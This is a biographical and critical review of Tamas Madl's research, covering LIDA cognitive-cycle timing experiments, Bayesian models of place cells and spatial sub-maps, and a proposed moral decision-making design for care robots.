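# Tamas Madl: From the LIDA Cognitive Architecture to Human Autonomy in AI Dialogue

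## First work with Stan Franklin: LIDA and the timing of cognition (to 2011)

Tamas Madl is a cognitive scientist and machine-learning researcher at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) in Vienna. Madl's work began with a computer model of the human mind, moved on to spatial memory and moral decisions in care robots, and then to how conversations with AI affect people's own reasoning. In the earliest work, Madl tried to test a very broad theory of cognition against measurements in milliseconds.

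After five years in the data-processing department of a technical college in Vienna, Madl entered the third year of a computing degree at the University of Central Lancashire and graduated with first-class honours in 2009. That October Madl began the joint master's programme in cognitive science at the University of Vienna, which combined neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and machine learning. From July to September 2010 Madl worked full-time at the University of Memphis with Stan Franklin, whose group had developed LIDA, the Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent. LIDA is a cognitive architecture, a computer model of the mind's parts and how they work together, meant to cover many tasks with one mechanism. Madl's job was to build a program on top of LIDA and set its internal timings to values that neuroscience could support.

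The first result was a journal article, *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011). Bernard Baars is the psychologist whose theory LIDA builds on. Much of the article went into Madl's master's thesis, *Tuning and Verifying a Psychologically Plausible Cognitive Architecture* (2011), which Robert Trappl, the head of OFAI, supervised.

### Global workspace theory and the LIDA cycle

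Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processes that run in parallel, unconsciously, and with little access to one another's results. A content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of these processes at once. The function of consciousness, on this view, is to get information to whichever process can use it. Baars compares the mind to a theatre in which attention spotlights one part of the stage, and an audience of experts in the dark can all react to what it shows.

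Madl calls LIDA agents (programs that sense an environment and act on it) functionally conscious, meaning that some of their information is globally available for choosing actions and for learning. Madl says the model neither explains nor implements subjective experience.

Franklin's group holds that all human cognition consists of repetitions of one short routine, the cognitive cycle, which Madl and colleagues divide into nine steps. Suppose somebody is reading a novel when a kettle begins to whistle in the next room. Feature detectors respond to the sound and activate the matching entry in perceptual memory (step one). The percept enters the workspace, a preconscious working memory that also holds the last few lines of the novel (step two). There it cues memories of filling the kettle five minutes ago and of the previous kettle boiling dry (step three). Attention codelets, which are small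 special-purpose processes, each scan the workspace for one kind of content, such as sudden noises or the plot of the book, and form coalitions with whatever they find. The coalitions compete (step four). The one with the highest activation wins, and its content goes out to the whole system (step five), at which point the reader becomes conscious of the kettle.

The broadcast then brings up matching schemes from procedural memory, such as turning off the hob or shouting to someone in the kitchen (six). A scheme is a template that links a context to an action and its likely result. The schemes take on the details of this kettle and this hob, and gain activation from the reader's feelings and goals (seven). Action selection picks one (eight). As the reader carries it out, an expectation codelet monitors the result and brings any failure to consciousness, such as the kettle still whistling (nine).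 The same broadcast also drives learning, so the reader can recall the episode later.

The numbered parts run continually, each at its own rate, rather than one after another. A new cycle can start before the last has finished, as long as conscious contents still arrive one at a time. Only the broadcast and the choice of action impose an order. Walking to the kitchen, planning and deliberation each take many cycles.

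Much of this had not been implemented in 2011. Madl separates the conceptual model, which covers everything above as well as things like a self, from the computational model, which covers only what had been fully specified and programmed. The first beta version of the software came out in June 2011, a month before the date on the thesis. Language and reasoning had no exact specification or code, and the sensory-motor memory that turns a chosen action into particular movements was still unwritten. Madl and colleagues describe the framework as almost completely implemented in one place and partially implemented in another. In the thesis, Madl describes it as being at "a very early stage", which seems fairer. Madl's own agents ran without episodic memory, so they skipped step three, and Madl wrote their few possible actions by hand. A spatial memory module came only with Madl's doctorate, and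 a LIDA design for moral decisions came later still.

### How long one cycle takes

If cognition is made of cycles, a cycle should have a measurable length. Madl and colleagues estimated it from published experiments with good time resolution: electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the skull (EEG and MEG), electrodes inside the skulls of patients, and transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a patch of cortex. They left out studies that relied only on functional MRI, because blood oxygen responds too slowly. (They put the delay at several minutes. It is really a matter of seconds, but that is still far too slow.)

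They estimated that perception takes 80–100 ms after a stimulus appears. In recordings from epilepsy patients, activity in the visual cortex revealed the category of a seen object by 100 ms. Magnetic pulses to the visual system impaired vision most between 80 and 100 ms and very little afterwards. This is the firmest of the estimates because quite different methods agree on it.

Madl and colleagues placed the conscious broadcast at 200–280 ms after the stimulus. Researchers usually estimate this timing by comparing brain activity when people notice a stimulus with activity when they miss the same stimulus. In experiments with briefly flashed and masked words, electrodes inside the skull pointed to 200–300 ms. Scalp recordings in similar experiments gave 270 ms, and an MEG study with a faint grating gave 240 ms. Madl and colleagues used only the lower limits of such results because they thought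 the later activity was probably involved in choosing an action.

The estimate for action selection, 60–110 ms from the broadcast, has the least support, as the authors partly acknowledge by noting how few experiments there are. They got most of the figures by subtraction. In one EEG study, activity linked to attention appeared at 220 ms and activity linked to the decision at 300 ms, which leaves 80 ms for deciding. For another estimate, they took the window in which magnetic pulses disturbed a choice between hands and subtracted their own estimate of the broadcast time. This assumes that the choice waits for the broadcast, which is itself part of the model. One of the resulting values was 20 ms, which they dropped as an outlier.

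The total adds only the last two estimates, because perception falls within the 200–280 ms before the broadcast. The shortest cycle is 200 + 60 = 260 ms and the longest is 280 + 110 = 390 ms.

A separate argument gives a lower bound on the length of a cycle. Some neuroscientists connect each conscious content with a burst of fast gamma waves synchronised across distant brain regions. These synchronised groups form and dissolve at the pace of the slower theta rhythm, 4–7 waves a second. If one theta wave carries one conscious content, a cycle must last at least as long as a wave, about 140 to 250 ms. The estimate of 260–390 ms is above that bound, so cycles must overlap if new contents are to arrive at the theta rate, which LIDA permits.

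Madl and colleagues call these ranges working estimates. The experiments behind them used very simple stimuli and mostly did not require recall from memory, which would have lengthened responses. The estimates are still fairly close to those of older models. ACT-R, the best-known cognitive architecture, allows 185 ms for perception and cognition and 50 ms for movement, although the 50 ms covers only executing the movement, which LIDA's cycle leaves out.

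### Three software agents

Madl then built agents that took the same tests as human subjects. The simplest one watches a light and presses a button when it turns green. Over 30 trials it took 283 ms on average. People take 190–220 ms. Madl and colleagues subtract about 20 ms for the signal to travel from brain to hand and use 200 ms as the human figure, which makes the agent about 40 per cent too slow. They suggest that people prepare the movement before the light changes, which LIDA could not yet do. This is plausible, and there is evidence for such preparation in the brain, but they offered the explanation after the fact and did not simulate it.

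The second agent addressed an older dispute. The psychologist John Stroud had proposed that consciousness comes in separate moments, that people can't perceive the order of events within a moment, and that no percept belongs to two moments. In 1968 Alan Allport tested this idea by repeatedly showing subjects a line that jumped upwards through 12 positions on a screen, followed by a blank screen for the same amount of time. Subjects adjusted the speed of the display. They saw movement when it ran slowly and 12 stationary lines flickering together when it ran fast enough. Allport recorded the cycle time at which movement disappeared, once while subjects sped the display up and once while they slowed it down.

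If a Stroud moment lasts 50 ms, then with a 50 ms cycle every moment contains all the lines and the blank, so successive moments look the same and nothing appears to move. Nothing should appear to move at 100 ms either, because moments full of lines then alternate with empty ones, which produces flicker. A subject speeding up a slow display should therefore stop at 100 ms, and one slowing down a fast display should stop at 50 ms. (Madl and colleagues attach the two descriptions to the wrong cycle times, but this doesn't change the predicted gap, which is half the longer cycle.) Allport's twelve subjects showed no such gap. In a second version, the line used the whole screen and there was no blank.

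| Cycle time at which movement disappeared | Humans, speeding up | Humans, slowing down | LIDA agent, speeding up | LIDA agent, slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half screen | 95.5 ms | 81.4 ms | 96 ms | 96 ms |
| Full screen | 86.2 ms | 70.7 ms | 84 ms | 84 ms |

LIDA's conscious moments are also discrete, but the objection does not apply to them because they can share contents. A recent or important percept can persist into the next moment, so full moments do not alternate with empty ones, and only one threshold remains.

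This reconciles discrete consciousness with Allport's data but gives little positive evidence for it. Allport's alternative to Stroud's account, a continuous moment that slides along with the incoming stream, also predicts a single threshold, and discrete moments with enough carry-over will behave much like a sliding one. The table also shows that the agent is within about 2 ms of the humans when they speed the display up, but 13 to 15 ms too high when they slow it down. Madl and colleagues treat the human difference between the two directions as not significant, and it is nowhere near a half. But it goes the same way in both versions of the experiment, and the agent shows no such difference. In a 2016 book chapter, "Continuity and the Flow of Time", Madl returned to the puzzle of why discrete moments should feel continuous.

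The third agent, which Madl added in the thesis, deals with the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures, they often miss the second if it comes 200–500 ms after the first, but usually catch it if it follows immediately. Madl copied an experiment in which 24 people each saw 72 streams of eight photographs, at 107 ms a picture. The agent had to report cars and aeroplanes among faces. This required recognising objects in the photographs, so Madl gave LIDA its first working object recognition, which correctly identified 84 to 89 per cent of test images, depending on the category.

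To model the attentional blink, Madl drew on the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that releases norepinephrine across much of the cortex and so strengthens the processing of whatever matters at that moment. In monkeys, these cells fire strongly after a target and then inhibit themselves for a while. Madl gave LIDA's attention codelets a shared activation level that rises and falls in the same way and contributes to the strength of every coalition.

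When the second target comes one picture after the first, both arrive before the slump in activation and join the same coalition, so the agent reports both. When one distractor separates the targets, it arrives while activation is still high and its coalition starts out strong. The second target arrives at 213 ms, during the slump, and gets a weak coalition. The next distractor strengthens the distractor coalition further, so that coalition wins the broadcast and the target never becomes conscious. By 427 ms activation has recovered, and the agent can again report a second target.

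The account may also explain related findings. People who are thinking about their holidays show a smaller attentional blink, which is hard to explain if the blink comes from a shortage of attention. In monkeys that are less focused on a task, the locus coeruleus has a higher resting level of activity and reacts less sharply to targets, so the slump should be shallower. And because a coalition carries no record of order, people should mix up the order of two adjacent targets, which they do. Madl lists ten such findings and argues that LIDA can explain all of them, more than any of the eight rival models in the comparison. But he explains them only in words. The agent simulated just the basic effect, at three intervals, and Madl plots the result beside the human curve without a numerical measure of fit. In *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink*, a conference paper from the following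 year, Madl and Franklin call their account preliminary and leave the other effects to future simulation.

### From matching data to modelling minds

Madl concludes that the agents make LIDA more plausible as a model of human cognition. The strength of this support depends on how much freedom Madl had to adjust the agents.

The reaction-time agent hardly counts as a test. Madl and colleagues list its five main timing settings: 20 ms for sampling the environment, 30 ms for detecting features, 200 ms for running the attention codelets, 200 ms for the longest wait between broadcasts, and 110 ms for retrieving and selecting an action. They chose the perception and attention settings so that the broadcast would fall in the range they had already derived. The settings therefore largely determined the average of about 283 ms. They say that this agent was meant to adjust the settings, and that consistent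 results prove neither the cognitive cycle nor the timings.

The settings are more credible because Madl took them from brain research and did not fit them to the behaviour the agents had to reproduce. Madl's stronger argument is for keeping the settings fixed across experiments. Almost any model with enough adjustable numbers can match one experiment. If the same numbers, fixed in advance, also match a second and a third experiment of a different kind, the match is less likely to be luck. Where they fail, the failure shows which module needs revision. This principle is sound, and few models of single laboratory tasks attempt to follow it.

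The settings did not stay entirely fixed. Madl and Franklin state that the blink agent used the parameters of the earlier agents except for the new attention signal, which they obtained by interpolating the monkey recordings. Taking the curve from monkeys is much better than drawing it to fit the human results, but the curve produces most of the blink, so the unchanged settings explain little of it. The blink was also not an entirely new test, since Madl and colleagues had already cited its time course to support their estimate for the broadcast. The outcome of Allport's task depends on how long percepts persist, which is not among the five listed values. Together, the three experiments supply perhaps eight human numbers to match (one reaction time, four cycle times and three accuracies), which is not many for an architecture with so many components.

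Another problem is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Bowman, Wyble and colleagues (2007) name two prominent models of the attentional blink. One is based on the locus coeruleus. The other, their own, explains the blink by how the mind encodes targets into working memory, and it also reproduces a broad range of human results. A good match to the blink therefore can't show which model is right. Madl accepts the general point and writes that a reasonable claim to model the human brain would need agents that perform a much wider range of high-level tasks.

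This is partly why Madl claims only psychological plausibility in the title of the thesis. He argues that the conceptual model has biological support, because it draws on neuroscientific theories, but concedes that parts of the programs do not. The first two agents have no vision; their detectors only read off whether a light or a line is on. The third finds features in pictures with a standard computer-vision algorithm that Madl chose because it was robust, fast and possible to finish in time. If his argument works, the agents share with people the organisation of the process and its timing. Franklin and his group later went further, writing in *Embodied Intelligence* (Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues, 2022) that LIDA "makes no claims about brains whatsoever".

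That retreat looks prudent given later evidence about global workspace theory, which underlies LIDA. In 2025 *Nature* published a large adversarial test by the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of a neural version of the theory and of its rival, integrated information theory, had agreed on their predictions in advance. Brain recordings from 256 people contradicted important predictions of both theories. For the workspace theory, the frontal cortex carried information about only some of what people consciously saw, and the expected burst of activity when a picture disappeared was largely missing. LIDA's cycle can still hold as a psychological model, but the 2011 timings are more vulnerable because Madl and colleagues date the start of conscious processing from when areas beyond the sensory cortex, including prefrontal areas, become highly active.

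## Doctoral research at Manchester: spatial memory in people and robots (to 2016)

None of the 2011 agents had to navigate. In the doctorate that followed, Madl tried to give LIDA a spatial memory that would still work in something like a real town, where sensors are inaccurate and there is a lot to remember.

By 2012 Madl was publishing from the School of Computer Science at the University of Manchester. Ke Chen supervised the doctorate, and Daniela Montaldi of the School of Psychological Sciences co-supervised it. The university awarded the degree on 6 April 2016. Franklin and Trappl continued to co-author the main papers. A grant from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council supported Madl's work at Manchester.

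Madl's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Mechanisms in Spatial Cognition* (2016), places the work between robotics and cognitive science. Roboticists had good methods for building a map while locating the robot on it, but they were not interested in whether brains could do the same. Cognitive scientists were interested in brains, but their models often ignored noise, uncertainty and the size of real places. A 2015 review of such models in *Neural Networks*, by Madl, Chen, Montaldi and Trappl, separates the neural-network models that researchers had tested in real environments from those they had only simulated.

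OFAI ran a project on the same problem from 2013 to 2017, funded by the Austrian Science Fund and with Trappl as its contact. According to OFAI's *LIDA* page, existing models of spatial memory covered a few isolated processes, and most working cognitive architectures could not use spatial information to plan or navigate in real environments. OFAI planned to add a spatial memory to LIDA, run it on a PR2 humanoid robot, and compare the robot's routes, maps and planning times with those of people.

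### Combining uncertain cues

An animal can track its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Every step adds a small error, and the total eventually becomes useless unless the animal corrects it by looking at its surroundings. What it sees is also uncertain, so it needs a rule for how much to trust each source.

Bayesian cue integration weights each source by its reliability, defined as one divided by the square of its standard deviation. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

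combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined standard deviation = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose self-motion puts a landmark at 10 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and vision puts it at 12 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The reliabilities are 0.25 and 1, so vision gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is (2.5 + 12) / 1.25 = 11.6 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.89 m. This is slightly more certain than vision alone, so adding the less reliable cue still improves the estimate. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the two errors are independent and normally distributed, because multiplying the two bell curves then gives a narrower one with its peak at 11.6 m.

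There was already some evidence that people behave roughly like this. In an experiment by Nardini and colleagues, adults had to return an object to its original place, and their responses varied less when they could use both landmarks and self-motion. Madl wanted to know whether single neurons show the same pattern.

### Place cells

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when an animal is in a particular location, the cell's place field. Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2012) had already stated the theory in the title of a technical report, *The Hippocampal-Entorhinal Complex performs Bayesian Localization and Error Correction*. Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on rat recordings from other laboratories in the more cautiously titled *Bayesian Integration of Information in Hippocampal Place Cells*.

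The model rests on three assumptions. Place cells weight their inputs by reliability. The size of a place field reflects how uncertain the animal is about its position there. And uncertainty about the distance to a wall or object grows in proportion to that distance. Together they give a formula for the size of a place field:

σ = 1 / √(aₚ + aₒ Σ 1/dᵢ²)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances to the walls and objects, aₒ measures how precisely the animal judges distance, and aₚ is the reliability of path integration. Madl and colleagues set aₚ to zero, which leaves one parameter to fit. If only the two end walls of a 254 cm track are counted, the formula predicts that a field in the middle will be about 3.6 times as long as one 25 cm from an end.

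Ten rats had run along a track of this length, only 10 cm wide, and their place fields were indeed larger towards the middle. Madl and colleagues draw one curve for a rat in the middle of the track's width and another for a rat close to a side wall, and 85 per cent of the fields lie between the two. Their conclusion that the curves explain most of the variance doesn't follow from this, because a wide enough band will contain most of the points whatever their pattern. In their formula the uncertainty falls to zero at the side wall, so the lower curve can be drawn almost as low as one likes.

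Two other rats had run around a circular track with eight objects and a barrier on it. Their fields tended to be smallest near the objects, and the correlation with the model was 0.56 for one rat and 0.55 for the other. The model explained only 22 and 20 per cent of the variance. This rose to 66 and 60 per cent when Madl and colleagues let the model ignore some of the objects, which added nine parameters. All these figures are for field sizes after smoothing, which removes much of the scatter.

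The third data set is the best test because the model had to predict data it had not been fitted to. Six rats had looked for food in four boxes of different shapes. Madl and colleagues fitted the model to the place fields in the two oblong boxes and then predicted the firing in the large square one. The prediction explained 60 per cent of the variance, against 68 per cent for bell curves fitted directly to the square-box data. That is good for such a simple model, but the result covers only 16 of the 28 fields, because they discarded the other 12 as too asymmetric to fit a bell curve.

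An older model fits these boxes better. In that model, place cells add up inputs from cells that respond to boundaries at particular distances and directions. Madl and colleagues admit that it fits better but defend their own model as simpler, because the older one needs up to seven parameters for each place cell, which would mean more than 700 for the circular track.

In *Correction*, Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2015) fixed four figures whose images had appeared under the wrong captions. They did not change the captions, the model or the reported results.

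### Whether neurons compute this way

Madl and colleagues also propose how a neuron might do the multiplication. In their proposal, a place cell receives spikes from a grid cell, which tracks the animal's movements, and from a border cell, which responds to nearby walls. If the place cell fires only when spikes from both arrive within about 7 milliseconds of each other, it will fire mostly where both inputs are strong, and its firing will approximate their product. In a simulation with values typical of hippocampal cells, the resulting position was off by about 5 per cent. They say they had no physiological data yet to support this mechanism.

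So the argument depends mostly on the place-field data, and I don't think they are enough to support it. The theory is needed mainly to explain how landmarks correct path integration, but the analysis leaves path integration out. There was a decent reason for this on the two tracks, where the electrodes were in a part of the hippocampus that gets little input from the path integrator. But it means the fits only concern how cells combine information about several walls and objects.

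They also do not distinguish the Bayesian account from the older boundary model. That model also assumes that cells respond less precisely to more distant walls, so it can produce smaller fields near a wall without weighting cues by reliability. A more telling experiment would keep the box unchanged, make one cue less reliable, and check whether the place fields shift towards the other cue by the predicted amount.

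Madl's statements vary in strength. The 2014 article says it does not claim that place cells implement a statistical equation, whereas the thesis calls the results the first evidence for Bayesian inference in neurons that represent location. Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2017), in *A computational cognitive framework of spatial memory in brains and robots*, repeat the claim to be first but say that how the brain encodes uncertainty is an open question. They favour a code in which each spike is like one guess at the animal's position, and the spread of the guesses shows the uncertainty. They support this partly by arguing against a popular alternative, in which a higher firing rate means greater certainty. Place cells fire more at speed, so under that proposal a rat would be surest of its position when running fastest. This is a fair objection to the alternative, but not direct evidence for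 the code they favour.

### How people divide up a town

Besides knowing where things are, an agent has to store the layout of a whole town and find things in it quickly. Psychologists had evidence that people keep several smaller maps instead of one large one, but did not know what determines which buildings are grouped together. Madl, Franklin and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Structure of Spatial Representations*, proposed that the mind groups buildings that are close in a "psychological space". Closeness in this space depends on physical distance and on features such as appearance and purpose, and each person weights these differently.

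People can't report such groups directly, so Madl and colleagues inferred them from recall. Each participant listed the same five buildings seven times, five times starting from a given building and twice from any building they liked. Buildings that came next to each other in all the lists, in any order, counted as one sub-map. For example, someone who always names the café and the bakery together, and the school, the pool and the gym together, has two sub-maps. A single lapse of attention can hide a group, so the researchers removed lists that had an unusually large effect on the result.

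To check that the sub-maps matter outside the recall task, they asked people recruited online to estimate distances between pairs of buildings in a city they knew well. The pairs were about 1.24 km apart on average. The average estimate was 676 m when both buildings were in the same sub-map and 1,139 m when they were not. A difference this large makes it much less likely that the sub-maps only reflect how people list things.

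For the virtual-reality experiment, 50 Manchester students each explored 20 small environments with five buildings, which differed in position, colour, name and whether they were shops or houses. In each environment, the student delivered a package from a shop to a house, then drew a map from memory and did the recall task. The analysis included only 12 students, because the other 38 too often drew maps that were no better than random.

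The program used the first 15 environments to learn each student's weights. Each contained a pair of shops, a pair of houses and a fifth building somewhere in between, and the program learned from which pair the student recalled the fifth building with. After seven of these environments, it began to place the fifth building where its prediction was least certain, to learn as much as possible from each trial. The last five environments were random, and a clustering method that also determines the number of groups was used to predict the student's sub-maps in advance.

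The model got 75 per cent of the test maps completely right, and 83 per cent of the pairs of buildings. With weights taken from simple correlations, it got only 59 per cent of the maps right. Madl and colleagues compare the 75 per cent with the 0.4 to 3.1 per cent expected from assigning each building at random. This is probably too easy a comparison, because 30 of the 44 test maps had only one sub-map, and the analysis left out buildings that students had recalled separately from any group. If the scoring also left them out, a program that always put every building in one group would have got about 68 per cent of the maps right.

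The results from real cities are more convincing. Another 73 people did the task for several sets of buildings they knew well, and the model learned from some sets and made predictions for the others.

| Experiment | Maps | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, five buildings | 44 | 75.0% |
| Real cities, five buildings | 185 | 68.6% |
| Real cities, eight buildings | 48 | 79.2% |

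The 185 five-building maps contained 310 sub-maps, at most two per map, so about two thirds of the maps had two. Always guessing one group would be right for only about a third of the maps, and the model was right twice as often.

Distance was the most important feature, especially the distance people had drawn on their own maps. Visual similarity combined with walking distance also helped in the five-building condition. Straight-line distance alone predicted about two maps in five. When Madl and colleagues used one set of weights for everybody, accuracy fell to between 42 and 60 per cent, which supports the idea that different people group buildings by different features.

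Participants also grouped similar-sounding names together. They may have memorised the lists by repeating the names to themselves, in which case some of the groups come from verbal memory rather than a map. In the later real-city experiment, Madl and colleagues cued participants with a highlighted position instead of a written name, and report that the correlations with name similarity became insignificant. However, the best set of features for five buildings still included name similarity. Madl and colleagues also limit their conclusions to people who form accurate, structured maps, and the virtual-reality experiment suggests that many people don't, at least for places they have only just seen on a screen.

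### Spatial memory in LIDA

In *Towards real-world capable spatial memory in the LIDA cognitive architecture* (2016), Madl, Franklin and colleagues built these mechanisms into LIDA. The agent's map is a grid of "place nodes" in the workspace. Each node stands for a region of the environment and can have links to objects seen there and to the agent. Six structure-building codelets maintain the map. Two of them attach objects to places and cut the links between nodes at boundaries such as the edge of a road.

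The localisation codelet keeps many guesses about the agent's position. When the agent moves, the codelet shifts each guess by the same movement plus some random error. When the agent sees a landmark, the codelet discards the guesses that fit the sighting badly and averages the rest to estimate the new position. This approximates Bayesian cue integration without requiring normally distributed errors, and it works much like the proposed place cell that fires only when its inputs coincide.

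Small errors still build up on a long walk. Suppose the agent walks round several blocks and returns to the church where it started, but its estimate of its position is 8 m off. The map correction codelet moves the last position by 8 m, positions halfway round by about 4 m, and the first ones hardly at all. Madl and colleagues connect this with hippocampal replay, in which a rat's place cells fire again in reverse order after a run. They present this method of correction as the first that brains could implement for large maps. The idea is attractive, but reverse replay is also compatible with other functions, such as consolidating memories.

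The map structure codelet divides the map into sub-maps with the clustering method from the study of recall. It uses distance, function and boundaries.

The codelet for routes comes from a 2013 conference paper by Madl, Franklin, Chen and Trappl, *Spatial Working Memory in the LIDA Cognitive Architecture*. Activation spreads from a goal through the grid, and the agent always steps to the most active neighbouring node. With several goals, this can produce long detours, so the codelet first plans a rough route on a coarse map and then refines it on more detailed ones. The resulting routes are nearly optimal. Madl and colleagues compared this planner with people on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of places.

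Parts of the system are not meant to resemble a mind. The agent recognises buildings and roads with ready-made neural networks, which Madl and colleagues describe as existing technology for a problem outside their scope. They also concede that place cells do not form a regular grid. More importantly, the agent could not yet store its maps in long-term memory, so it had only a spatial working memory.

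Madl was also second author of two general accounts of LIDA from these years. A 2014 overview by Franklin, Madl, D'Mello and Javier Snaider lists spatial memory among LIDA's memory systems and presents the architecture as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (2016), by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, explains that during the cycle the agent consults spatial memory, along with its other memories, to update its picture of the current situation.

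### The planned robot and the simulated one

OFAI's project page shows a simulation of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, rather than the PR2. The simulated robot explores an environment with the layout of a participant's home town. A video shows the camera image, the road and landmarks that the agent has recognised, and the map it builds. In 2014 Franklin and colleagues described work on a physical PR2 as under way, but noted that LIDA's agents still ran in simulated environments. The results that Madl and colleagues published in 2016 also come from simulation.

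Madl reports that the agent coped with noise and complexity in simulations of participants' actual cities, and that it matched the participants' spatial accuracy. This task is much harder than pressing a button when a light turns green, since one agent had to combine perception, localisation, mapping and planning. It is less clear how much we can learn about people from this match, because the agent's accuracy depends on how much error Madl and colleagues build into its sense of movement. It would be stronger evidence if the agent made the same particular mistakes as people. Madl and colleagues say that standard robotics methods do better, but they were not trying to build the most accurate robot.

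The simulator has the same interface as a real robot, so the control program should in principle run on one without changes. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent would find its way around a real town. Madl and colleagues had trained its object recognition on rendered images of the same buildings that were in the simulation, and their method for updating landmarks assumes that the agent can reliably tell which landmark it is looking at. Changing light, traffic and similar-looking buildings on real streets would test both the recognition and this assumption. In the profile *Tamas Madl* on OFAI's website, Madl later described the LIDA work as "cognitive-architectural simulation with robotic embodiment", which is accurate only if a simulated body counts as embodiment.

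## A design for moral decisions in care robots (2015)

During his Manchester doctorate, Madl worked with Franklin on a different use for LIDA, choosing acceptable actions for a robot that looks after elderly or disabled people. Their chapter, "Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture", appeared in Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015), a book that grew out of a two-day workshop at OFAI. Trappl's introduction describes the chapter as a first attempt to implement moral decisions in LIDA. The chapter is mostly a design, part of which runs in a small simulation.

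### Moral decisions without a moral faculty

Franklin had already worked on the theory with Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre and the philosopher Colin Allen. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), they argue that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision. Most moral decisions are quick and depend on feelings. Harder ones take many cognitive cycles, as in their example of someone considering whether to copy the office's Photoshop onto a home computer.

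One attention codelet, a "proposer", brings the idea of copying the software to consciousness, which starts a timer. The idea cues the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory, because the agent has learned to associate the two. An "objector" codelet then brings the rule to consciousness, which stops and resets the timer. A "supporter" codelet may then bring up the argument that the software would serve the company's own projects, which restarts the timer. If the timer runs out without another objection, the agent copies the software.

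To keep the argument from going on forever, each restart allows less time, and a codelet loses strength whenever it gets its content into consciousness. This makes a decision more likely, but not better. An unanswered objection can lose because the agent has already considered it several times or because a deadline is near. Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure can force an inadequate choice. They also call LIDA itself "morally neutral" because an agent built on it could act on strong impulses and ignore other people's needs. They didn't know whether the approach would scale to complex situations.

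### Constraining the robot

Madl and Franklin adopted most of this machinery but narrowed the problem. People disagree about which ethical theory is right, and the theories are too vague to program. But a robot that only fetches things and calls for help does not need rules about promise-breaking or just wars. Its designers only have to make sure it acts ethically in the tasks it can perform and the places where it will work. Madl and Franklin also thought the problem was urgent. Companies had sold about three million service robots in 2012, a fifth more than the year before, so robots were going into use before the ethical disagreements were settled.

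Madl and Franklin's running example is Care-O-Bot, an existing robot with an arm, walking supports, two cameras and a laser scanner. It had already fetched and carried objects in demonstrations, and could in principle help people stand up, set a table or call a doctor. They propose constraining such a robot at four levels. Three come from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's division of cognitive processes, which Wallach and colleagues had also used, and the fourth is the robot's body. The last column of the table covers CareBot, a simulated agent they use as an illustration.

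| Level | Proposed constraint | CareBot |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive (the body) | Limit force, speed and range of movement | Limited speed; carries only light objects |
| Reactive (direct responses) | Leave out dangerous actions, such as a full swing of the arm; let a negative feeling block an action | Perception and actions designed for a few tasks |
| Deliberative (comparing options) | Recall rules from memory; in a dilemma, simulate the result of each option | Not implemented |
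| Metacognitive (thinking about thinking) | Check the rules themselves, for example against Kant's categorical imperative | Beyond what the LIDA software supported |

Kant's imperative is to act only on principles that one could want everybody to follow. An agent might test a rule against this imperative by simulating the results of applying the rule in many scenarios. Madl and Franklin considered this intractable with the computers and cognitive models they had.

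The physical limits are the most dependable of the four because a weak arm can't crush anybody, even when the software is wrong. But these limits only prevent harm that the robot does by force. A slow, weak robot can still bring the wrong medicine, or carry on delivering lunch while somebody lies on the floor. These are probably the more common dangers for a care robot, and preventing them depends on the reactive and deliberative levels.

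### Feelings and rules

A feeling in LIDA is a node in perceptual memory. It is always positive or always negative, and its current activation determines its strength. The model needs feelings only as signals that influence attention and action.

Madl and Franklin use such nodes for what they call bottom-up decisions. Suppose one feature detector responds to quick, uncontrolled downward movement and another responds to cries for help. Both pass activation to a node for "concern". If a patient falls and shouts, the node becomes active enough to win the broadcast, which brings up the behaviour "call emergency". All this can happen within a single cognitive cycle. The values come from the design, because somebody has to choose the detectors, the strength of their links to "concern", and the behaviours that concern can bring up.

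Top-down decisions use explicit rules, which the designers store in the agent's declarative memory. The agent recalls a rule when its situation resembles the one the rule describes, or when a proposer or objector brings it up. Simple rules link features of a situation directly to an action. A utilitarian rule requires the action with the best total effect on everybody's wellbeing. Applying it takes much more work, because the agent would have to imagine each option in a part of its workspace called the "virtual window", estimate how every person affected would feel, and compare the totals.

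The number of simulations soon becomes unmanageable, though Madl and Franklin give no figures. As a rough calculation, if each person might react to an action in one of three ways, and any combination of reactions is possible, one person gives 3 outcomes, five people give 243 and ten give 59,049. The agent would need to estimate everybody's feelings in each outcome, for every available action.

Madl and Franklin would therefore limit the time and the number of people simulated, and let the bottom-up feelings decide whenever a dilemma exceeded the limit. This at least gets the robot to act, but it leaves the most complicated dilemmas to the cruder mechanism, whose weights the designers will have chosen with simpler situations in mind.

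### Writing the tests first

To build such a system, Madl and Franklin adopt an approach from the philosopher Thomas Powers. In *Incremental Machine Ethics* (2011), Powers argues that programmers can make progress without a finished theory of ethics or machine intelligence, by adapting a machine's constraints each time it gains a morally relevant ability. Madl and Franklin call this adaptive incrementalism. Developers start with a few behaviours whose consequences they understand well, test them, and add, change or remove constraints as they learn more.

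Madl and Franklin's own addition is moral test-driven development. In ordinary test-driven development, a programmer writes a test for a feature before writing the feature, and reruns all existing tests after every change. Studies had linked this practice to fewer software defects. Madl and Franklin suggest testing the robot's conduct in the same way. For each of the robot's functions, the developers write several simple tests, each of which simulates a situation and defines acceptable and unacceptable outcomes.

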